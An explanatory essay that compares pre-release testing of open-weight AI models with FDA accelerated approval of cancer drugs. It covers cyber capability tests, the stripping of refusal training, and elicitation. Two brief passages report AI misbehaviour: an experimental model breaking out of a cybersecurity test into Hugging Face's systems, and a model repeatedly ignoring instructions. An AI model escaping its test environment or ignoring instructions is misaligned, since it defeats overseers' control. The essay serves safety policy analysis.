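# Safety evaluation before an irreversible AI model release when time is short

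## Why a model release cannot be undone, and what is tested before it

Pre-release evaluation means testing an AI model before the public can use it. The evaluators may work for the developer, a government institute or a private firm. They look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, for unwanted behaviour, and for gaps in the model's safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop harmful use. If they miss a fault in a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can usually correct it later. Once the developer has published the model as a download, it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. Developers released several of the most capable models of 2026 as downloads, some after a week or two of testing.

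### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, so they contain whatever the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the model is finished, its weights can be copied by downloading them.

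A hosted model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, runs only on its provider's servers. Users send it requests through an app or their own software and get answers back without access to the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Other arrangements fall in between. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, and some publishers of weights attach licences that forbid certain uses.

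People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The missing information matters more for science than for safety. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model without its training data and code, but the weights alone are enough to repurpose it.

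### What a developer gives up by publishing

The provider of a hosted model can monitor requests for signs of abuse, filter out dangerous questions or answers, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. When someone finds a way round the safeguards, the provider can fix the weakness for every user at once. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model. These controls all depend on traffic passing through the provider's machines, which it no longer has to do once the model is published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these controls as "lost permanently".

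Released weights carry only the model's own training, including its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse the refusal training easily. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody switch to it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person can find a copy stored elsewhere. Licences are an even weaker barrier. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

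Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a hosted model later but cannot close an open one. A needless delay means losing some months of use, whereas a mistaken release lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework together with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so the view is shared by a developer that releases open models. In August 2026, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified its own GLM-5.3 after release, even though it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

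### What open weights are good for

Developers and users accept the loss of control because open weights have benefits that a hosted model lacks or offers only on the provider's terms. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims without asking permission, and testers who play the attacker can use the same tools a real attacker would. Some safety research, notably interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model), is impossible without the weights, and AISI itself uses open-weight models for some of its work. The permanence also appeals to some users, because a provider can change or retire a hosted model but not a copy they have downloaded.

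Open-weight models can also serve local needs and run on local hardware. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a crop-disease model that East African farmers run on their phones without a signal. Organisations can keep sensitive records on their own premises. Open-weight models are often cheaper too. AISI estimated that one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

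An incident in the summer of 2026 supports the argument that open models help defenders. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face's staff first turned to commercial American models to analyse the attack, but those models refused to examine some of the malicious code. The staff used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, concludes that open systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The incident shows that a hosted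 model's safeguards can prevent defenders from using it when they need it, but one incident does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models.

The last benefit is political. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful AI systems. Tse and colleagues make a similar case on behalf of countries outside the small group that builds such models.

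Whether these benefits justify a release depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues say they may outweigh the added risk "in the case of models that are not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite that passage but omit this condition. A pre-release evaluation has to check whether the model meets it.

### What evaluators test

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran such tests on Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published the weights. One test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, completed in order, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached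 step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was for the model to run code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Safeguard tests check whether a model will help someone it should refuse. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks above. Results are often more mixed. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, both with deceptive prompts and with instructions planted in material it was reading. CAISI adds that people who host the model themselves can get round its safeguards, so test results for an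 open-weight model describe its safeguards only as they stand on release day. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and say that the same attacks failed against Claude. The tester's position matters here, because they published this through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

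Behaviour tests measure what a model does without being asked, which matters as much when the user is honest as when the user is a criminal. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 for both ability and behaviour. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so a claim that it passed its safety tests means little unless readers know which tests it passed.

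A test result also means little unless the reader knows how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the most a model can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The simplest example is setting a token limit. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and an evaluator must decide how many a model may use on a task before the attempt counts as a failure. Lyptus Research measured hacking skill by the length of the tasks a model could complete, in hours of human work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex completed 3.1-hour tasks with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5-hour tasks when the limit was raised to ten million.

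Repetition has a similar effect. Kimi K3 stalled in nine of its ten runs through "The Last Ones" and finished all 32 steps in the other. An evaluator with time for only one run would probably have reported that the model could not complete the attack.

### Why time is short

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI issued their assessment on 23 July and called it preliminary. They ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. CAISI's fuller study of GLM-5.2 ended on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. Z.ai was announcing the model's successor by 14 August.

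Releases come this fast because developers are racing and the distances between them are small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Three more months of testing would have more than doubled that gap, and few companies willingly give up such a position. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in general ability since the start of 2026 at four months.

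AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, the area where governments have tested most openly. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from tests on simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

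*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than AISI's earlier figure, but the gap may not have widened, because the two were measured differently. AISI counted from one model's release to another's, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October figure as a distance from the present. A gap counted that way grows daily until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag, for example, rose from 64 days to 93 in a month, although its score did not change. GLM-5.3's lag would be nearer five months if counted from late August, when Z.ai had planned to publish the model's weights.

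These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the most advanced systems may be larger. But the gap between publicly available models is the relevant one for defenders' planning. AISI calls this gap preparation time, meaning the months in which defenders can use the best hosted models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without the safeguards.

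The following evidence on GLM-5.3 became public only after the two weeks Z.ai had set aside in August. CAISI's assessment appeared on 17 September and Anthropic's on 29 September. Irregular's results came at the end of October. In the same week, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes, already public but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

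Drug regulators have long faced decisions of this kind. Under the US system of accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug on early evidence if it then tests whether patients benefit. When a model's weights are about to become public, evaluators must work out what conclusions a few days or weeks of testing can support, how to label findings that later work may overturn, and what follow-up is still possible after the release.

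## How drugs approved on early evidence turned out

Companies cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA normally wants trials showing that the drug helps patients. Accelerated approval is an exception for serious diseases that lack good treatments, and it often rests on an early measure such as tumour shrinkage. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 of these approvals up to June 2025. Most were for cancer drugs, and several research groups have followed those long enough to measure how often the early evidence proved right and how long it took to correct the mistakes.

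### How accelerated approval works

Accelerated approval grew out of the AIDS epidemic. In the 1980s a conventional trial had to run until enough patients had fallen ill or died to reveal a difference between treatments, and people with AIDS did not have that time. Activists argued that dying patients should be free to risk taking an unproven drug, and in October 1988 they protested at the FDA's headquarters. Researchers could get a faster answer by counting CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. A drug that kept the count up would probably keep patients alive, though nobody could yet be sure. In 1992 the FDA created a formal programme for approving drugs on this kind of evidence. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) credit this step to patients' demands for a more flexible standard.

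A company using the programme first runs a trial that measures a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory result, scan or physical sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The FDA then judges whether the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The trial must show convincingly that the drug changes the surrogate, but it remains uncertain whether that change will lead to the benefit.

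If the FDA grants accelerated approval, doctors can prescribe the drug while the company runs a confirmatory trial, which usually compares it with existing treatment. The FDA can convert this to regular approval if the trial has a good result. After a bad result, or no result, the company can give up the approval or the FDA can withdraw it.

Each approval covers an indication, meaning the use of a drug for a particular group of patients, so a drug can lose one indication and keep the rest. The cancer drug Keytruda lost an indication for small cell lung cancer in 2021 and another for stomach cancer in 2022, according to the FDA's *Withdrawn* list, but doctors still use it widely for other cancers. The studies below therefore count indications instead of drugs.

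The early evidence is usually modest. Tibau and colleagues examined 102 cancer indications that the FDA eventually converted to regular approval. For 84% of them, the main measure had been the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks or recedes by a set amount. The typical trial had 143 patients, and 69% had no comparison group.

### Why a surrogate can mislead

Du, Zhang and Yang (2026) point out in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* that malignant tumours seldom shrink by themselves. This makes response rate a useful early measure, because shrinkage is good evidence that the drug is having an effect even in a single-arm trial, where every patient gets the drug. Shrinkage is much weaker evidence that patients will live longer.

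A trial in which every patient takes the new drug cannot show whether patients live longer on it than on the older treatment. Suppose the drug shrinks tumours in 35 of 100 patients. The other 65 have had the side effects without any benefit, and some of them may have missed a treatment that would have worked. Among the 35, the surviving cancer cells may be resistant, and the tumours may grow back within months. Average survival across all 100 patients could be longer than on the older treatment, the same or shorter.

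Patients whose tumours shrink tend to outlive those whose tumours do not, but this does not prove that shrinking tumours extends lives. Those patients may have been healthier to begin with, or had a slower cancer. A surrogate is useful only if, across many trials, drugs that improve it more also improve survival more. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that found only a weak to moderate relationship for the common cancer surrogates. These include progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, which is less closely tied to survival than its name suggests.

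Small trials also miss side effects, whatever the endpoint. If a side effect affects one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance that a trial of 100 patients will include no cases. With 300 patients, the chance falls to about 5%. Du and colleagues give 300 patients as the minimum for describing a drug's common harms, yet 53% of the US single-arm approvals they studied were based on trials with fewer than 100 people.

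### What the confirmatory trials found

The most cited follow-up study, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024), covers 46 cancer indications that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. An indication counted as beneficial only if a confirmatory trial showed longer survival or better quality of life. Twenty indications (43%) met that standard and 19 (41%) did not. The other seven (15%) still had no results after a median of 6.3 years.

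Of the 39 indications with results, 20 showed a benefit, or just over half. The 43% figure is lower because it also includes the seven indications with unfinished trials. Some accounts have counted those seven as failures and claimed that 57% of the drugs failed. The number with a benefit could rise if longer or larger trials find benefits that these trials missed, or fall if some of the improvements that passed the statistical test are too small for patients to notice.

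The FDA converted 29 of the 46 indications (63%) to regular approval, although only 20 had shown a benefit in trials. At least nine therefore received regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better. Of the rest, ten (22%) left the market and seven (15%) were still in trials.

This happened because the FDA often accepted one surrogate as confirmation of another. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions among cancer indications that the FDA first approved between 2013 and 2023. The FDA relied on overall survival in 19 cases, on progression-free survival in 21, and in seven on tumour response, the same sort of evidence that had justified the accelerated approval. It converted the remaining indication despite a negative trial. Not always waiting for survival data is defensible, because people with slow cancers may live for years and take several other drugs,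 which blurs any difference that the first one made. Cliff, who led the study, suggests in the American Association for Cancer Research article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that trials in such cancers should collect good data on quality of life, but many did not.

The confirmatory trial also often tested a different use of the drug. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval was for a different indication from the accelerated one, commonly for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. Companies have good reason to test promising drugs in more patients, but a trial in a different group can leave open whether the drug helps the original patients, especially if the trial fails. Cliff said in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that once the FDA has converted an approval, it becomes harder to get further trials finished on time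 and to withdraw the drug.

### What patients gained by not waiting

Naci and colleagues tried to measure both the benefits and the harms of approving cancer drugs early, whereas a record of failed trials shows only the harms. They estimated how many people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, took a cancer drug after it received accelerated approval but before that approval was converted to regular approval or withdrawn. They used the latest trial data to model how much longer those people lived than they would have on standard treatment. The study covered 90 indications that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, and an estimated 178,708 patients.

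Early access gave these patients an estimated 76,164 extra years of life by the end of 2022, an average of about five months each. Three of the 90 approved indications accounted for 68.4% of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab (Keytruda, which lost two other indications) for one form of lung cancer, and pemetrexed given in combination for a similar form. Forty-one of the 90 gave no gain, and four appeared to shorten lives.

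About 80% of the patients took drugs for indications that later won regular approval, and 17% took them for indications that companies or the FDA later withdrew. The second share rose to 26% in 2020. Regular approval is a generous measure of success, though, for the reasons Liu and colleagues found. Only 45% of the patients took a drug for an indication with a proven survival benefit. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year of life gained was $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

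The breast cancer result depended partly on the timing of follow-up. Drugs extended survival in three of the six breast cancer indications. Decisions on those three took 16 months on average, compared with 36 months for the indications without a survival benefit. Patients therefore had more than twice as long to start a drug that would not extend their lives. Naci and colleagues modelled ending early access after 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, and found that the cost of each year of life gained would have fallen by about a third.

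These estimates come from a model that set the survival gain to zero where no survival data existed, which probably understates the benefit. Where insurance records could not show which indication a patient had, the model used the one with a survival benefit, which overstates it. The pattern of a few large successes and many drugs that did little remained when the researchers changed these assumptions.

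One industry study was more favourable. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients in ordinary care and found better outcomes with most of the accelerated-approval drugs it studied than with existing treatments for solid tumours. Most of its authors work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. Doctors may also give a new drug to fitter patients, who would have done better anyway. A randomised trial removes that difference, so it deserves more weight where the two kinds of study conflict.

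### Why the follow-up runs late

Du and colleagues found 161 US cancer indications that had won accelerated approval on single-arm trials by August 2025. The FDA had converted 71 to regular approval, and 23 had been withdrawn. Of the 67 still awaiting confirmation, 18 were past the deadline for their confirmatory trials. The FDA had allowed more than five years for these trials in 34% of the 161 approvals. In China, which has a similar system, four of 78 unconfirmed indications were overdue, but most of China's approvals are recent, so fewer of their deadlines have arrived.

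The 23 US withdrawals took 5.0 years on average, and the slowest took ten. Sixteen followed a confirmatory trial that missed its goal. In five of the others, the company failed to recruit enough patients or never supplied the required data, so no one learned whether those drugs worked.

The simplest cause of delay is a late start. In 21 of the 102 conversions that Tibau and colleagues studied, the confirmatory trial had not begun when the FDA granted accelerated approval. Those indications took a median of 5.6 years to convert, compared with 2.8 years where a trial was already running. Some of that difference may come from the companies, since a well-organised company with a promising drug is more likely to start its trial early.

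Recruiting patients for a confirmatory trial is harder once the drug is on sale. A patient who can get it by prescription has little reason to join a trial that may assign them to the older treatment, and newer drugs may make the planned comparison out of date. For example, Gilead's blood cancer drug Zydelig won accelerated approval in 2014. According to Citeline's *‘Dangling’ Cancer Indications In US*, the company gave up two of the drug's indications in 2022 because changes in treatment had made it hard to enrol patients in the confirmatory trial.

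Companies also have little financial reason to finish confirmatory trials quickly. They can start selling a drug once it has accelerated approval, at prices that *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval* describes as high despite the uncertain benefit. A successful trial makes those sales more secure, but a failed one can end them, so a company that suspects its drug does not work gains from delay. Naci and colleagues estimate that Medicare alone spent an extra $2.9 billion on indications that were later withdrawn.

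Tibau and colleagues found that drugs which extended survival converted to full approval in a median of 2.2 years, and the rest in 3.7. Companies may move faster when they have good results to report, but large effects also show up sooner in trials. The data cannot separate these explanations, so they do not prove that companies stall on purpose. Either way, an overdue trial is a reason for patients and doctors to be cautious about the drug.

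Results from the original trials helped predict which approvals would later be withdrawn. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) scored the original trials for 133 indications on a European scale that weighs a cancer treatment's benefit against its side effects. Indications with low scores had 4.6 times the odds of later withdrawal, although the uncertainty range was wide (1.5 to 14). For drugs aimed at a known genetic feature of the cancer, the odds of withdrawal were about a quarter of those for other drugs. Two thirds of the trials had low scores, so the FDA regularly approved drugs that looked weak at the time.

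Starting the confirmatory trial early seemed to bring an answer sooner. Drugs that were eventually withdrawn stayed on the market for a median of 3.8 years if the trial was running at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. An early start did not clearly change a drug's chance of withdrawal once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

### Makena and the 2022 reform

A drug can stay on sale after its confirmatory trial shows no benefit, as happened with Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 because an early trial found that it reduced births before 37 weeks, a surrogate measure for healthier babies. The confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found no reduction in premature births and no improvement in the babies' health.

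The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, but the manufacturer had a right to contest the proposal at a hearing. Covis Pharma, which by then owned the drug, argued that most women in the second trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and faced a lower risk than the Americans who most needed treatment. It wanted to keep the drug available for a narrower group while it ran another study. Its doubt about the trial was reasonable, but the evidence for Makena was still one favourable study against a larger unfavourable one. At the hearing, two years after the proposal, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The approval ended in April 2023, more than three years after the trial results.

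By then Congress had passed a law, in December 2022, that let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. Companies must now report on their trials' progress every six months. The law also gave the FDA a shorter procedure for withdrawing approval. The company can reply in writing, meet the agency's leadership and appeal, but it can no longer delay a decision with a full formal hearing.

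The FDA has since explained in draft guidance how it intends to use these powers. In March 2023 it described the weaknesses of single-arm cancer trials and encouraged companies to use randomised ones. Early tumour results from a randomised trial can support accelerated approval while the same patients stay in the trial until survival data arrive. In January 2025 the FDA defined a trial as "underway" if the company has begun enrolling patients, has a target completion date, and can show that its plans will meet that date.

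The FDA first used the new withdrawal procedure for Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma drug whose confirmatory trial had failed. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and ordered it in February 2024, about seven months later. The same stage had taken 30 months with Makena.

It is harder to tell whether the law has improved the programme as a whole. The FDA's list of cancer withdrawals has 14 entries for 2021 and 2022, after the agency began pressing companies over drugs whose benefits were unconfirmed but before the law could have had any effect. The list has nine entries for 2023 and 2024, and none for 2025. BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) reports that the next withdrawal came in April 2026. The count may have fallen because the FDA has cleared its backlog, become more selective, or become less vigilant.

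Some of the speed-up in withdrawals also came before the law. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years across drugs approved from 2013 to 2017. Part of that fall reflects shorter follow-up, because by 2023 a drug approved in 2017 could not yet have been on the market for 9.9 years.

Du and colleagues report that US approvals based on single-arm trials have declined, and think that stricter guidance contributed. They add that as more cancers have effective treatments, fewer qualify for approval based on single-arm trials. A proper test of the law needs indications that the FDA approved after 2022. Conversion takes a median of about three years, so the first of these results only started to come due in 2026.

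### Zepzelca, and a trial that did not settle the question

Zepzelca shows why having a trial under way may not be enough. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. A large trial combining Zepzelca with another drug then failed to show longer survival, and in March 2021 a law firm petitioned the FDA to withdraw the approval. According to FDAnews' *FDA Turns Down Withdrawal Petition for Lung Cancer Drug Approval*, the FDA refused because the trial had not used the approved dosing schedule. That reasoning was sound, since a drug can fail at one dose and work at another. But it meant the first large trial had not answered the question the approval left open, and patients waited five more years for a trial that did.

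The second trial, LAGOON, randomly assigned 724 people to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of Zepzelca with the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, or standard chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports median survival of 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone, 10.9 months on the combination and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. Neither Zepzelca group had a proven advantage over standard chemotherapy, and median survival was shortest in the group that took the drug as the FDA had approved it.

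Zepzelca did cause serious side effects in fewer patients, 35% of those who took it alone compared with 64% of those on standard chemotherapy. Some patients might accept a slightly shorter life in exchange for a gentler drug, but Zepzelca had been approved in the hope that it would help patients live longer.

The manufacturer, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the results on 12 June 2026 and said in August that it would give up the indication. The FDA withdrew it on 30 September, 110 days after the results were announced. By then the drug had been on sale for this use for more than six years, and the evidence had been pending for nearly all of that time.

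Zepzelca is still on the market. In October 2025 the FDA approved it in combination with another drug for an earlier stage of the same cancer, based on a separate trial. Blenrep, a drug for multiple myeloma, lost its accelerated approval in 2023 and returned in late 2025 as part of a combination that had beaten standard treatment, according to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology*. A drug that fails a confirmatory trial for one use can still be approved for another if the company produces better evidence.

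### Tavneos, where the early evidence was itself in doubt

Promised follow-up studies can also fall behind for drugs approved through the ordinary route. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of studies of products already on sale are behind schedule. One of them concerns Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare diseases in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. The FDA approved Tavneos through the ordinary route in October 2021, based on one trial with 331 patients. Its own review team had advised against approval, and its outside advisers were split.

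Because the safety data were limited, the FDA required a further study of harms, including liver damage. The manufacturer planned to enrol 300 patients but had enrolled 21 by its latest annual report, according to an April notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.

Meanwhile doctors were seeing the harm that the study was supposed to measure. FDA (2026) identified 76 cases of liver injury with reasonable evidence that Tavneos was responsible. Fifty-four patients went to hospital and eight died. The count ended in October 2024, but the FDA did not publish its warning until 31 March 2026. Sixty-six of the cases came from Japan and five from the United States. Amgen (2026), which acquired the drug in 2022, says it knows of no US deaths from liver injury among more than 8,000 patients. Case reports can reveal a danger but not how common it is, because doctors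 miss or don't report some cases and nobody counts everyone who took the drug. A study of a known number of patients could have measured the rate.

In April 2026 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw Tavneos, mainly because it concluded that the original manufacturer, ChemoCentryx, had manipulated the results of the one trial. The first analysis had found no statistically significant advantage for Tavneos in keeping patients' disease under control for a year (p = 0.10, above the 0.05 threshold for significance). Company staff who could see which patients had received the drug then picked nine for reassessment. The outcome changed from failure to success for five patients on Tavneos, and the p-value fell to 0.013. ChemoCentryx sent the FDA the second analysis without disclosing the first.

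Amgen confirms that the reassessment took place but says it corrected genuine errors. The FDA replies that staff who already knew the result looked for errors whose correction would help the drug, and that no reanalysis can now repair the trial. The FDA's argument is stronger, because even if all five corrections were right, nobody searched as carefully for mistakes that had favoured the drug.

The European Union revoked its approval of Tavneos in August 2026 (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). In the United States, Amgen (2026) formally contested the proposed withdrawal in July. During its original review, the FDA had asked ChemoCentryx when it first saw the unblinded results and received a misleading answer. The FDA learned of the first analysis only in 2025, from an expert's report in a lawsuit by the company's shareholders.

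## Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

An AI developer that releases a model after a few weeks of testing and lets others examine it properly afterwards is doing something much like accelerated approval. The comparison fails if the later tests go badly, because nobody can withdraw published weights the way the FDA can withdraw a drug.

### What the two have in common

Drug regulators and AI evaluators both use quick measurements as proxies for the outcomes they care about. Regulators use tumour shrinkage as a proxy for longer life, and evaluators use a model's progress through a simulated company network as a proxy for the damage criminals could do to a real one. Either proxy can mislead. A model might complete the simulated attack but fail against a company whose staff notice it. A model that fails the simulation might still help a skilled criminal with the one step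 they were stuck on.

The drug proxies are better understood because researchers have checked them against survival in many finished trials. AI evaluators have no comparable collection of released models with known test scores and measured harm.

Drug companies and AI developers both gain from releasing products quickly, but drug companies also have a reason to be cautious. They make most of their profit on new products, so they need to keep the regulator's trust for the next application (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). An AI developer has this reason only if a regulator can hold up its next model.

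Interest in follow-up also fades after a product is released. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 follow-up commitments attached to drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of them. AI developers usually have no obligation to do follow-up studies, and they soon have a new model to launch.

### Doubt about benefit and doubt about harm

After accelerated approval, the main open question is whether the drug helps. AI evaluators mainly ask whether a model is dangerous, because users find out for themselves whether it is useful. A weak test therefore has the opposite effect in AI evaluation from the one it has in drug approval.

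A drug company has to show that its drug does something, so a trial too small to detect an effect usually counts against the drug. In a test for dangerous abilities, finding nothing counts in favour of release, so an evaluator who sets a low token limit or allows only one attempt makes the model look safer. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA demands stronger evidence than drug companies would need to satisfy themselves, so the companies run more tests. A similar rule for AI would have to specify how hard evaluators must try to elicit dangerous abilities, or developers could meet it with tests unlikely to find any.

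Drug side effects are a closer parallel than drug benefits, because a small trial can miss a rare side effect just as a short evaluation can miss a rare success by a model. But drug regulators usually know which side effects to look for, as the FDA did with liver damage from Tavneos.

### Who bears the harm

A cancer patient who takes an unproven drug accepts a risk in the hope of a personal benefit. The AIDS activists of the 1980s based their case for early access on that choice. Their argument does not apply to a hospital attacked by a ransomware gang using a downloaded AI model, because the hospital never agreed to the risk.

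Drugs can also harm people who don't take them, as when overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect others, and a chatbot can harm the person using it. But the dangers that evaluators look for most before a model's release, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, mainly harm third parties.

Early access to cancer drugs lengthened some patients' lives, and delaying an AI model could also deprive people of something useful. However, a developer can offer a hosted version while evaluators continue to test the weights. Users then miss only the benefits of having the weights themselves, such as privacy, lower prices or the chance to study the model's internal workings.

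Doctors also control access to prescription drugs, and a doctor who reads about a failed trial can stop prescribing the drug before the FDA acts. No one has a similar role when someone downloads a model to commit crimes.

### Withdrawing a product and testing it again

The FDA often takes years to withdraw a drug, but withdrawal works because the manufacturer stops supplying it and existing stocks run out. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell call drug approval "reversible at least in fact."

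A developer can withdraw a hosted model, much as a manufacturer can withdraw a drug. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, after another company found a way round the model's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using it, even those living in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the model down for everyone. It restored access weeks later with tighter safeguards. If Anthropic had published the weights, downloaded copies would have kept working during the shutdown.

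Open weights are much easier to retest than drugs. Confirming that a cancer drug works can take years, and a drug company may control the records, as ChemoCentryx did with Tavneos. Published weights stay fixed, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat an old test on exactly the same model or try a new one. The developer cannot hide a bad result that outsiders can reproduce. A hosted model is harder to check because its provider may change it between tests.

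A retest still measures what a model can do, which is only a proxy for the harm people do with it. It may also miss the versions in use, since people can alter the weights and share the modified models. If the retest shows that the release was a mistake, defenders can use the warning and developers can be more careful next time, but the model remains available.

It is therefore easier to confirm a judgment about open weights than one about a drug, but harder to correct a mistake. The FDA can end a mistaken drug approval once the trial results are in, whereas a mistaken release of weights remains a danger until defenders have fixed the weaknesses that the model exploits, or until the model no longer adds anything to what attackers already have. A promise of later testing therefore helps to justify selling a drug early, but it is a much weaker reason to publish weights.

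### Why Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval fits AI

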